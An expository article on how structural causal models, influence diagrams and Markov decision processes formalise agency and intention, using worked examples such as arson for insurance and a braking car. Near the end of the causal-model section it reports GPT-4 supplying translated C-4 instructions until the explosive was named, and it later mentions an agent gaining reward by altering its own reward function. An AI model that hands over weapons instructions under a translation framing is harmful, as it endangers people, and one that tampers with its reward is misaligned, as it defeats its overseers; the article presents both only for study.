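# Causal models and Markov decision processes as representations of agency and intention

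## What it means to intend an outcome

Structural causal models and Markov decision processes are mathematical frameworks for describing what an agent can do, what its actions bring about, and which results it values. A structural causal model represents a situation as variables joined by equations, so researchers can work out what would follow from a different action. A Markov decision process represents repeated choice as a set of states that an agent moves between by acting. Researchers use both to give exact answers to questions that people usually settle by judgement, such as whether a system is an agent and whether it intended a result or merely produced it.

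Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this story to separate causing an outcome from intending it. Bob causes and foresees both the payout and the loss of the car, but he intends only the payout. Neither causation nor foresight distinguishes the two outcomes, so a definition of intention needs another criterion, and most definitions use the agent's reasons for acting.

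### Four senses of the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word. Bob has an intention for the future if he resolves on Monday to burn the garage on Friday. He acts with an intention if he strikes the match in order to collect the insurance money. He strikes the match intentionally if he does it on purpose rather than by fumbling with the box. Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a much wider sense, meaning that a mental state is about something. Bob's belief that his policy covers fire has intentionality in this sense because it is about the policy, and it would even if he had never thought of arson.

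Elizabeth Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply changes its meaning between the first three uses, but one can occur without the others. Someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book has an intention for the future and has not begun to act on it. It also seems possible to do something intentionally without intending it. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Anscombe, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, realises that the water is poisoned, and carries on pumping. He poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. By the same reasoning, Bob destroys Alice's car intentionally, although he does not intend to destroy it.

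Most of the formal work concerns the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues choose this sense explicitly because it relates to the agent's reasons. The choice has some philosophical support. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) reads part of Anscombe's *Intention* (second edition, 1963) as arguing that intentional action depends on intentions in acting. Anscombe analyses intention mainly through the question "Why?". In her best-known example, a man moves his arm to pump water, pumps to replenish the supply of a house, and replenishes the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" describes the same action more broadly.

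An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball into the air and, with the same movement, unintentionally breaks a window. To ask whether someone acted intentionally, we therefore have to specify which outcome we mean. The formal tests all apply to a named outcome or to a variable that could take different values.

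### Ends, means and side effects

An end is an outcome that the agent wants for its own sake, at least for the purposes of the analysis. Bob's end is the insurance money. A means is an outcome that the agent brings about because the end depends on it. The burning of the garage is Bob's means, because the insurer pays for a burnt garage. The loss of Alice's car is a side effect, because Bob's action causes it but he would receive the payout without it.

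Direct intent covers both ends and means. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes the concept from criminal law, where an agent can intend something without liking it. Few people enjoy having a tooth out, but a patient may intend it as a way to avoid toothache later. A good end also does not cancel the intent behind a bad means. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

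Oblique intent covers outcomes that the agent foresees as practically certain but wants neither as an end nor as a means. Bob obliquely intends the destruction of Alice's car. If he had thought the fire had a one in three chance of spreading to the car, he would not have intended its loss even obliquely, and a lawyer would ask instead whether he was reckless, meaning that he consciously took an unreasonable risk. The distinction between direct and oblique intent matters in practice, although English law can treat either as sufficient for murder.

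### Would the agent still do it?

Most of the tests treat an agent as choosing by expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how much the agent values a result. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over everything that might follow from it, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is the action, the sum runs over the possible results *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of a result given the action. Suppose the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40, he cares nothing about Alice's car, and he puts the chance of payment after a fire at 0.9. Lighting the fire leaves him 60 better off with probability 0.9 and 40 worse off with probability 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. Leaving the garage alone has an expected utility of 0, so Bob lights the fire if he maximises expected utility.

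That sum explains Bob's choice, but it doesn't identify which results he was trying to bring about. Most of the tests identify these results counterfactually, by checking whether the agent would still act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In Ward and colleagues' informal version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

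If the insurer were just as likely to pay with the garage still standing, leaving it alone would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 to Bob, against 50 for burning it. He would leave it alone, so he intends to get the money. If lightning were going to burn the garage tonight in any case, doing nothing would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50, the same as burning it himself. The burning of the garage therefore also counts as intended, as a means should, even though Bob would rather keep the building. But if a falling tree were certain to crush Alice's car whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and burning it 50. Bob would still burn it, so the loss of the car was not part of his reason for doing so.

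Bob's feelings about Alice need not change this. Suppose he dislikes her, and the loss of her car is worth 5 to him. Burning the garage is now worth 55, and leaving it alone when the car is already doomed is worth 5, so he would still burn it. He welcomes the loss, but it is not why he lights the fire. If the loss were worth more than 40 to him, burning the garage would beat even the 90 he could get by leaving it alone and being paid anyway, and only the money and the car together would explain the fire. Agents often act for several reasons at once, so the formal definitions settle sets of outcomes as well as single ones.

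Another test is whether the agent would still act if the outcome were impossible. Ashton summarises two earlier definitions in roughly this form, one by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues from 2015 and one by Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner from 2018. Bob would not burn the garage if the insurer had cancelled his policy, because doing so would then be worth −40, but he would still burn it if Alice's car were fireproof. Anscombe made a similar point when she wrote that someone who accepts that Q will not happen if he does P cannot be doing P in order to bring about Q.

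The June 2021 version of Ashton's definition infers an aim more crudely, allowing an "implicit aim" wherever the agent had an alternative that it believed less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when they cannot directly observe what a defendant was thinking, and it gives the right answer for someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But it gives the wrong answer for Bob, because he could have left the garage alone, which was less likely to destroy Alice's car, and so the clause implies that he directly intends to destroy it. Almost any avoidable side effect that an agent foresees would likewise count as directly intended, leaving few cases of oblique intent. The counterfactual question distinguishes direct from oblique intent, but it requires knowing or assuming what the agent values.

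### Ashton's seven requirements

Ashton's 2021 version lists twelve things that a definition of intent for algorithms should satisfy. Ward and colleagues restate a shorter list of seven, which serves as a yardstick for the formal tests:

1. Knowledge of causal effect: an agent can intend only those results of its action that it foresees. If Alice had parked behind the garage without Bob's knowledge, he could not have intended the loss of her car in any sense.
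2. Foreseeable, not likely: long odds are no defence. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.
3. Subjective judgement: what counts is the agent's own view of causes and chances. A man who plants a fake bomb that the police have sold him as real intends an explosion that could never have happened.
4. Independence from success: intent does not wait on the result. If a working bomb fails to go off, the bomber's intention is what it was when he planted it.
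5. Means-end consistency: an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. A robot that sets out to fetch coffee intends to get the beans.
6. Oblique intent for side effects: an agent can intend, obliquely, what it does not desire. An owner who blows up his own plane in flight for the insurance obliquely intends the deaths of the passengers.
7. Commitment: an agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions. A hunter who has resolved to shoot whatever comes out of the bushes, even if he sees that it is a person, already has such an intention; a hunter who is still wondering what he would do has not.

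These requirements are more legal than psychological. Ashton derives them mainly from English and American criminal law, partly because he thinks a definition based on precedent will protect programmers better than one based on psychology or ethics. But English judges have consistently preferred to leave the meaning of intent to the good sense of juries, so the list is his reconstruction of a practice that the courts decline to spell out. Some of the requirements rule out excuses. Without the second, people could go unpunished for attempting something unlikely to succeed, and without the sixth, a bomber could claim that he intended only to get the money.

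The counterfactual question can identify intent even when the intended outcome is unlikely. Had Bob put the chance of payment at 0.5, the fire would still have been worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 to him, and he would still have intended to get the money. But the question does not capture oblique intent. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies two counterfactual definitions to the man who bombs his own plane and finds that neither counts the deaths as intended, so he adds a separate definition for them. Ward and colleagues claim to meet the other six requirements and deliberately leave out the sixth because they aim to capture only direct intent. That seems reasonable, provided nobody takes "not intended" in their sense to mean "not culpable".

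A formal model meets most of the five requirements missing from the shorter list by construction. One is that the agent must be free to choose between actions, and a test that compares actions needs at least two. Another is that the agent must do something. A person who has not bought a lottery ticket may hope to win but cannot intend to. A third is a causal link between the agent's action and the outcome, so a football spectator who cannot affect the match cannot intend his team's victory.

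The first and third requirements can be hard to apply to machines because both depend on what the agent predicts. An algorithm's predictions are in principle easier to inspect than a human defendant's, but Ashton notes that some learning algorithms, including "model-free" ones that have beaten people at a variety of games, learn which actions earn rewards without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause. For such a system, an analyst has to supply a causal model from outside, or infer one from behaviour, before assessing foresight.

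## Writing an agent's choice as a causal model

To work out whether Bob would still burn his garage if the payout were certain anyway, we need a model of which variables depend on which. An analyst builds one in four steps: choose the variables, write an equation for each, assign probabilities to the background factors, and mark which variables the agent decides and which measure what the agent values. The first three steps produce an ordinary structural causal model, which can also describe systems without agents, such as storms, and the fourth step makes it a model of an agent.

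### Variables, equations and settings

A variable stands for something that could have turned out differently, and it takes one value from a fixed list. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use three variables for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *A* is 1 if the agent pulls the lever, *O*₁ is 1 if the five die, and *O*₂ is 1 if the one dies. Two equations connect them:

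*O*₁ = 1 − *A*
*O*₂ = *A*

In a structural equation, the variables on the right-hand side cause the variable on the left. The second equation means that pulling the lever kills the man on the side track, so we can't rearrange it to mean that his death causes the lever to be pulled.

Most situations also involve influences that the model leaves out. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining a structural causal model as four things, ⟨**E**, **V**, **F**, P⟩. **V** is the set of variables the model explains (called "endogenous"), and **E** contains one background factor for each of them (called "exogenous"). **F** contains one function for each variable in **V**, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and its background factor. P is a probability distribution over the background factors, which must be independent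 of one another.

All the randomness is in the background factors, and the equations are deterministic. No variable may cause itself, even through a chain of others, so we can always solve the equations in order, from causes to effects. A setting assigns a value to every background factor. Once every variable has an equation, the setting therefore determines the values of all the variables. The probability of an event is the total probability of the settings in which it happens.

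### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. The simplest kind, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the equation with a constant. Fireproofing Alice's car, for example, replaces the equation for its destruction with *C* = 0. A "soft" intervention substitutes another function, such as one in which the car burns only if the wind is blowing towards it.

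Interventions show why a model needs equations as well as a table of results. In a variant of the trolley problem called "loop", the side track rejoins the main line before it reaches the five people, so pulling the lever saves them only because the trolley hits the man and stops. We can write this as *O*₂ = *A* and *O*₁ = 1 − *O*₂. Each choice has the same results in both versions. However, if we take the man off the side track by setting *O*₂ to 0, pulling the lever still saves the five in the original version but not in loop. His death is therefore a side effect in the original and a means of saving the five in loop, a difference that appears in the equations but not in the table of results.

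A counterfactual adds the requirement that the setting stays the same. Suppose Alice's car stands between Bob's garage and a rotten tree. The background factor for the car has three possible values:

| Night | Probability | Car if Bob burns the garage | Car if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.3 | Survives | Survives |
| Windy | 0.6 | Destroyed | Survives |
| Tree falls | 0.1 | Destroyed | Destroyed |

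Bob, who knows nothing about the weather or the tree, burns the garage, and Alice loses her car. What is the probability that she would have lost it anyway? Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out Pearl's three steps for answering such a question:

1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the background factors on what actually happened. The car did not survive, so the night was not calm. The other two cases had a combined probability of 0.7, which makes the probability of wind 0.6/0.7 = 6/7 and that of a falling tree 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.
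2. Action: intervene to make Bob leave the garage alone.
3. Prediction: solve the equations again with the updated probabilities. The car is now lost only if the tree falls, so the answer is 1/7, or about 0.14.

Before anything happened, the chance of losing the car if the garage was left alone was only 0.1. The counterfactual probability is higher because the loss of the car rules out a calm night.

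Statistics about fires and cars would not settle this answer. Suppose the fire brigade always secures the tree when it comes to a burning garage, so a tree that would have fallen destroys the car only if Bob does not light the fire. Let the probability of wind be 0.7 and of a calm night 0.2. Burning the garage still destroys the car with probability 0.7, and leaving it alone still does so with probability 0.1, so trials that record only the fire and the car could not distinguish the two models, however many were run. Yet under the second model, if Bob burns the garage and the car is lost, the night must have been windy and the car would certainly have survived without him. Hammond and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises for agents that choose at random, because infinitely many equations can typically produce the same probabilities of acting, and the choice between them can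 change the counterfactual answers.

### Bob's equations

For the rest of his story, Bob needs a simpler model, in which the insurer always pays and the fire always reaches the car. *D* is 1 if he burns the garage and 0 if he doesn't. *I* is 1 if he collects the insurance money, *C* is 1 if the fire destroys Alice's car, and *U* is his utility:

*I* = *D*
*C* = *D*
*U* = 10*I* − 2*D*

The money is worth 10 to him, and burning the garage costs him 2. Nothing is uncertain, so the background factors drop out and each expected utility takes one line:

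EU(*D* = 1) = 10 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 8
EU(*D* = 0) = 10 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 0

Bob therefore burns the garage.

By convention, a diagram of this model shows the decision *D* as a square, the chance variables *I* and *C* as circles, and the utility *U* as a diamond. Arrows run from *D* to *I*, *C* and *U*, and from *I* to *U*. No arrow leaves *C*, so nothing that happens to the car can affect Bob's utility.

The list has no equation for *D*, and this distinguishes an influence model from an ordinary causal model. In Everitt and colleagues' definition, every chance and utility variable has a function, but a decision variable has none until the agent selects one, which is called the agent's policy. If Bob's policy is *D* = 1, adding it to the other three equations gives an ordinary structural causal model, and the usual rules for interventions and counterfactuals apply. Some people object that treating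 Bob's choice as one more equation reduces an agent to a mechanism.

With the policy in place, we can also ask about one effect of an action separately from the others. Everitt and colleagues do this with "nested" counterfactuals, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different action. Suppose Bob leaves the garage alone but *I* has the value it would have had if he had burned it. His utility is 10 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 10, more than the 8 he gets from the fire. If instead only *C* has the value it would have had after the fire, leaving the garage alone is still worth 0.

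### What the agent knows when it chooses

An arrow into a decision variable is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when choosing. Bob's diagram has no information links so far. Let *V* be 1 if his insurance policy is still valid and 0 if it has lapsed, each with probability 0.5. The insurer pays only if the policy is valid, so *I* = *D* × *V*.

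If Bob can't check, he has to do the same thing whether or not the insurance is valid. Burning the garage has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so he burns it. With a link from *V* to *D*, his policy can depend on what he finds in the paperwork. The best policy is *D* = *V*, burning the garage only if the insurance is valid, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Everitt and colleagues call an observation "material" if removing its link lowers the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. Removing the link from *V* to *D* lowers it from 4 to 3, so *V* is material.

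A policy can also be random. The decision then has its own background factor, a private source of randomness that the agent may use. Most work on intention allows only one decision variable per model, but that single decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long series of actions.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

Influence diagrams are older than the equations. Shachter's *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, a 1980s paper that appeared online in 2013, traces them to a computer-aided modelling tool that Miller, Merkofer and Howard developed in 1976 and that Howard and Matheson extended in 1981. They were meant to help people make decisions. A decision tree needs a branch for every sequence of events and soon becomes unwieldy, while an influence diagram needs only one node per variable. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning*, another paper from that period, explains that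 the method assumed a single person or machine made the decisions.

These early diagrams were not fully causal, because an arrow between two uncertain events meant that one was informative about the other. An arrow could run from a barometer to a storm, for example. For this reason, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* described the ordinary influence diagram as inadequate for representing causal dependence. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter had proposed a special class of "causal influence diagrams" in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* in 1994, to combine decision analysis with causal modelling.

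In 2002, according to Everitt and colleagues, Philip Dawid became the first to propose combining such diagrams with deterministic equations and background factors. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes the influence model as Dawid's version with utility variables added. The model requires an equation even for variables that the agent cannot affect, so we can ask what Bob's fire would have done and also how he would have acted if his policy had lapsed. Decision analysts used the diagrams to advise whoever was choosing, but researchers now use them mainly to predict what a system trained to pursue an objective will do.

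Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents. In their multi-agent influence diagrams, each agent has its own decision and utility variables, which makes the diagram a compact way to write down and solve a game. The arrows between chance variables did not have to represent causes, so these diagrams were not causal models. Hammond and colleagues later introduced structural causal games, which also have several agents, but whose arrows represent causes and whose variables each have a background factor. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model. A structural causal game with only one agent is an influence model.

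Ordinary causal models assume that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged, but an agent that learns of a change may choose a different policy. For this reason, according to Hammond and colleagues, relabelling some variables as decisions and utilities is not enough. They also distinguish interventions made after the agents have settled their policies from those the agents know about in advance.

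The main example is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm's hiring system observes only whether the worker went to university. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. Suppose a law sends every worker to university. If the hiring system's policy is already fixed, the worker's expected utility could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, because the system rejects graduates in one equilibrium of the game and hires them in another. If the firm learns of the law before choosing a policy, it knows that a degree will no longer help it tell hard workers from lazy ones. Hiring everyone then gives the firm an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and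 rejecting everyone gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone and the worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

The same distinction matters for Bob. If the insurer secretly decides to pay him whatever happens, he still burns the garage and ends up with 8. If it tells him beforehand, he leaves the garage alone and ends up with 10. When we ask whether he would still burn the garage if the payout were guaranteed, we mean the case where he knows about the guarantee beforehand.

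### The agent's beliefs or the actual world

The same equations can represent what Bob believes or what is true. Ward and colleagues treat the belief reading as standard for judging intention, because intention depends on beliefs and desires. They find it more useful to read the equations as what is true when an observer has to infer intention from behaviour. The belief reading is also close to the original use of influence diagrams. *Integrating Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Decision Making*, another early paper, treats a fully specified diagram as a record of one decision maker's preferences, probabilities, alternatives and information.

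The two readings differ when the agent is mistaken. Suppose Bob doesn't know that his insurance has lapsed. In the model of his beliefs, *I* = *D* and the fire is worth 8, but in the model of the world, *I* = 0 and the fire is worth −2. The first model explains why he lit the fire, and the second predicts that he will end up with no garage and no insurance money. An analyst who used only the second would have to conclude that Bob was irrational or that he wanted something other than the money.

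Ward and colleagues discuss a harder case from the philosophical literature. Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. A model of the world has one variable for the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death, because they are the same event, but Louis's own model has two, and in it running over the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle. If we judged Louis by the model of the world, he would seem to have carried out his plan, because his driving caused the death he wanted. Judged by his own model, he intended neither to run the man over nor to kill his uncle by doing so. The belief reading seems clearly right here, although it requires us to know which events Louis treats as distinct as well as what probabilities he assigns.

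An agent may also be unsure which equations are correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent this uncertainty with an "epistemic state", which combines a utility function with a probability distribution over pairs of a causal model and a setting. If Bob is 80 per cent confident that the insurer will pay for a fire and thinks it may otherwise be bankrupt, the expected utility of burning the garage is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6.

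Games make it harder to read a causal model as an agent's beliefs. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the game's probabilities and payoffs, and they leave detailed differences in belief to future work. Modeling a disagreement between Bob and his insurer about how fires start would require extending their framework.

### Common mistakes in building the model

Leaving out a variable can make a question impossible to ask. In Bob's equations, *D* covers both striking the match and the burning of the garage. To ask whether the burning is a means, we need a separate variable for it, *G*, with *G* = *D*, *I* = *G*, *C* = *G* and *U* = 10*I* − 2*G*. The expected utilities are still 8 and 0, but we can now model a case in which lightning burns the garage while Bob does nothing. The choice of variables can also change the result of a test of intention.

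Leaving a common cause out of a causal model produces wrong probabilities. Suppose that half of all nights are windy, and that if Bob lights the fire on a windy night, the garage burns to the ground and the flames reach the car, while on a calm night neither happens. Once Bob lights the fire, the probability of both is then 0.5. If the modeller leaves out the wind and gives the garage and the car independent background factors, the model will put that probability at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An arrow from the garage to the car would correct the number, but it would wrongly imply that saving the garage would save the car. It is better to include the wind as a variable, with arrows to both the garage and the car.

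Omitting an information link misrepresents the agent's options. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that shows a user comedy, drama or addictive content. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that is addictive or matches that preference. The system gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can infer the preference from past behaviour, so the model has a link from the preference to the decision. Matching the preference and always showing addictive content therefore both achieve the maximum utility of 1.

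Without the link, the system has to guess the preference. Comedy or drama is then worth only 0.5, and addictive content becomes the only optimal choice. A modeller who left out the link would wrongly conclude that the system had no equally good alternative to addictive content. Yet the preference isn't material in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the highest achievable utility is 1 with or without the link. So even if an observation doesn't improve the agent's best result, leaving out its link may not be safe.

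The utility function is probably the easiest part to get wrong, because many utility functions fit a single choice. Bob burns the garage if his utility is 10*I* − 2*D*, which gives the fire a utility of 8. He also burns it if he enjoys Alice's loss as well and his utility is 10*I* + 3*C* − 2*D*, which gives 11, or if he doesn't care about the money and his utility is 3*C* − 2*D*, which gives 1. We can't infer which function is correct from the fire alone. If the car were fireproofed, Bob would not burn the garage under the third function, because the fire's utility would be −2, but he would still burn it under the other two.

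With a real system, it can be hard to tell whether researchers are mistaken about its utility or its beliefs. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Two explanations fit these replies. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the request named it. In that case, like Louis, it lacked a connection that the researchers' causal model contained, and it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. It may instead have recognised the instructions all along, and refused because the new wording changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, the researchers assumed the wrong utility, and GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user.

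## Writing an agent's choices as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. A car approaching a pedestrian makes such a series, whereas Bob makes only one choice, whether to burn his garage. The MDP is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from the rewards it receives.

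### States, actions and rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines a Markov decision process in six parts. The states are the situations the agent may be in, and the actions are what it can do. The transition function gives the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the agent moves to state *s*′ if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward function gives a number, R(*s*, *a*, *s*′), for each such move. The last two parts are the probabilities of starting in each state and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which sets the weight given to later rewards.

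In a Markov decision process, the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) gives an example from economics in which a consumer divides spending between two periods. In the simplest version, only the money left over from the first period matters in the second. But if people who spend a lot get used to it and later enjoy the same spending less, the state in the second period must also include what the consumer spent in the first.

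A policy gives the agent's action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with each one discounted by γ once for every step before it: *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman equation gives the highest value that any policy can achieve:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γV(*s*′)]

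The sum runs over the possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. V appears on both sides of the equation, but if the process ends after a fixed number of steps, we can compute V by starting from the last step and working backwards.

### The car and the pedestrian

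A car is far from a pedestrian and can brake or keep its speed. Braking takes it to the state "near, slow", and keeping its speed takes it to "near, fast". There it chooses again between braking and keeping its speed, and then it either hits the pedestrian or passes safely. The probability of a collision depends on the state and the second choice:

| State | Car brakes | Car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
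| Near, slow | 0 | 0.4 |
| Near, fast | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each braking costs 1 and a collision costs *c*, so the rewards are −1 and −*c*. There are only two steps, and we can set γ to 1. Suppose *c* is 10. Working backwards:

- Near, slow: braking is worth −1 and keeping speed is worth −0.4 × 10 = −4. The car brakes, so V = −1.
- Near, fast: braking is worth −1 − 0.3 × 10 = −4 and keeping speed is worth −0.8 × 10 = −8. The car brakes, so V = −4.
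- Far: braking is worth −1 − 1 = −2 and keeping speed is worth 0 − 4 = −4. The car brakes, so V = −2.

If *c* is 3, the car still brakes in both of the near states, which are then worth −1 and −1.9. When it is far away, however, braking is worth −2 and keeping its speed is worth −1.9, so it keeps its speed and brakes later. If *c* is 1, it never brakes. The four possible plans compare as follows:

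| Plan | Probability of collision | Return if *c* = 10 | Return if *c* = 3 | Return if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, brake | 0 | **−2** | −2 | −2 |
| Brake, keep | 0.4 | −5 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Keep, brake | 0.3 | −4 | **−1.9** | −1.3 |
| Keep, keep | 0.8 | −8 | −2.4 | **−0.8** |

The best plan changes at *c* = 2 and again at *c* = 10/3. Braking first and then keeping speed is never best, because it requires as much braking as the reverse order and makes a collision more likely. A car for which a collision costs 4 drives the same way as one for which it costs 1,000, so we can't work out the cost from the driving alone.

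Discounting makes this harder still. Let *c* be 10 again, but with γ at 0.25, so that rewards in the second step count for a quarter as much. Braking at the start is now worth −1 + 0.25 × (−1) = −1.25, and keeping speed is worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1. The car keeps its speed and brakes later, as it did when *c* was 3 and there was no discounting. An observer who assumed γ was 1 would underestimate the penalty for a collision.

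### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the car has always known its state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent instead receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state. It can keep track of the state with a belief state, *b*, which assigns a probability to each state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent updates it:

*b*′(*s*′) = P(*o* | *s*′) × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ P(*o* | *b*, *a*)

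The sum over the states *s* that the agent may have been in gives the predicted probability of each state the action may have led to. The factor before the sum gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car is near and fast, a collision has a reward of −10, and there is fog. A pedestrian is ahead with probability 0.5. The car has a sensor that raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if someone is there and 0.2 if nobody is. After an alarm, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Without an alarm, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. If *q* is the probability that someone is there, braking is worth −1 − 3*q* and keeping speed is worth −8*q*, so the car should brake whenever *q* is above 0.2. It therefore brakes after an alarm and otherwise keeps its speed.

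This policy has an expected return of −2.3. Without the sensor, the car would always brake and get −2.5. A car that knew for certain whether anyone was there would get −2. Benthall and Lujan likewise distinguish the best rule an agent can follow with the information it has from the best actions for an agent that knows everything.

The belief state matters for judging what the car was trying to do. Suppose the sensor stays silent and the car hits someone. In a model where the car sees the full state, it chose an action with a collision probability of 0.8. Given the car's beliefs, that probability was only 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.09.

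The next belief state depends only on the present one, the action and the new observation, so the Markov property holds again. We can therefore apply the Bellman equation to belief states, although even two underlying states give infinitely many belief states. The method assumes that the agent remembers everything relevant and updates its probabilities correctly. Benthall and Lujan avoid this assumption by repeating an influence model over time and including the agent's memory among its variables, so that memory can be limited or require resources. They argue that this makes their model strictly more expressive than a POMDP.

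### Turning the process into an influence model

We turn an MDP into an influence model by unrolling it, so that every step has its own variables. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) use a state, a decision and a reward for each step. Each state and each decision has an arrow to the next state, and each state has an arrow to its reward. An information link runs from each state to the decision in the same step. If the agent knows the transition and reward functions, it doesn't need links from earlier steps, because once it knows the current state, the past adds no information about future states or rewards.

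An agent that doesn't know these functions has to learn them from experience. The diagram then needs extra variables for whatever is unknown, and links from past states, actions and rewards to each decision. For a POMDP, we add a variable for each observation and replace the links from states to decisions with links from past and present observations.

For the car, let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be 1 if it brakes and 0 if it keeps its speed. *F* is 1 if the car is fast when it gets near, and *K* is 1 if there is a collision:

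*F* = 1 − *A*₁
*K* = 1 if *E* ≤ 10 × *p*(*F*, *A*₂), and 0 otherwise
*R*₁ = −*A*₁
*R*₂ = −*A*₂ − *cK*

Here *p*(*F*, *A*₂) is the probability of a collision from the first table, and *E* is a background factor that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. For example, if the car is fast and brakes, *p* is 0.3 and the car hits the pedestrian when *E* is 1, 2 or 3. An information link from *F* to *A*₂ lets the second decision depend on the car's speed. The car's utility is *R*₁ + *R*₂, or *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ with discounting. The MDP contains nothing that corresponds to *E*, so its transition probabilities do not determine counterfactuals.

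A shorter translation treats the choice of a whole policy as the only decision. As *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) explains in a footnote, the discounted sum of rewards is then the only utility. The car chooses between two actions in each of three states, so it has 2³ = 8 policies. These lead to only four different courses of action, because each first choice rules out one of the near states. The decision variable can therefore take the four plans as its values.

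The shorter translation hides some of the structure. If *c* is 3, the car first keeps its speed to avoid braking once, then brakes to reduce the probability of a collision from 0.8 to 0.3. The single-decision model has no separate variable for the decision to brake at the second step. To explain why the car braked, we would have to compare "keep, brake" with "keep, keep". The number of policies also grows quickly, and with 20 states and two actions there are more than a million.

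### Choosing between the frameworks

An influence model usually has a separate variable for each feature of a situation, while a basic MDP combines them into whole states. "Near, fast" combines the car's distance from the pedestrian with its speed, so the state alone doesn't show which of the two makes a collision likely. A factored MDP addresses this by building each state from several variables. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses a factored MDP for a more realistic version of the car example, with variables for positions, velocities and road conditions.

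The modeller chooses how finely to divide a state. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function that is part of the world, such as a program that the agent could alter. A diagram with a single variable for the whole state hides this possibility, while one with a separate variable for the reward function shows that the agent could get more reward by changing the function instead of doing its task.

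An MDP requires only probabilities, rather than the equations of a causal model. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from repeated trials, but they also need to know that the state includes everything relevant from the past.

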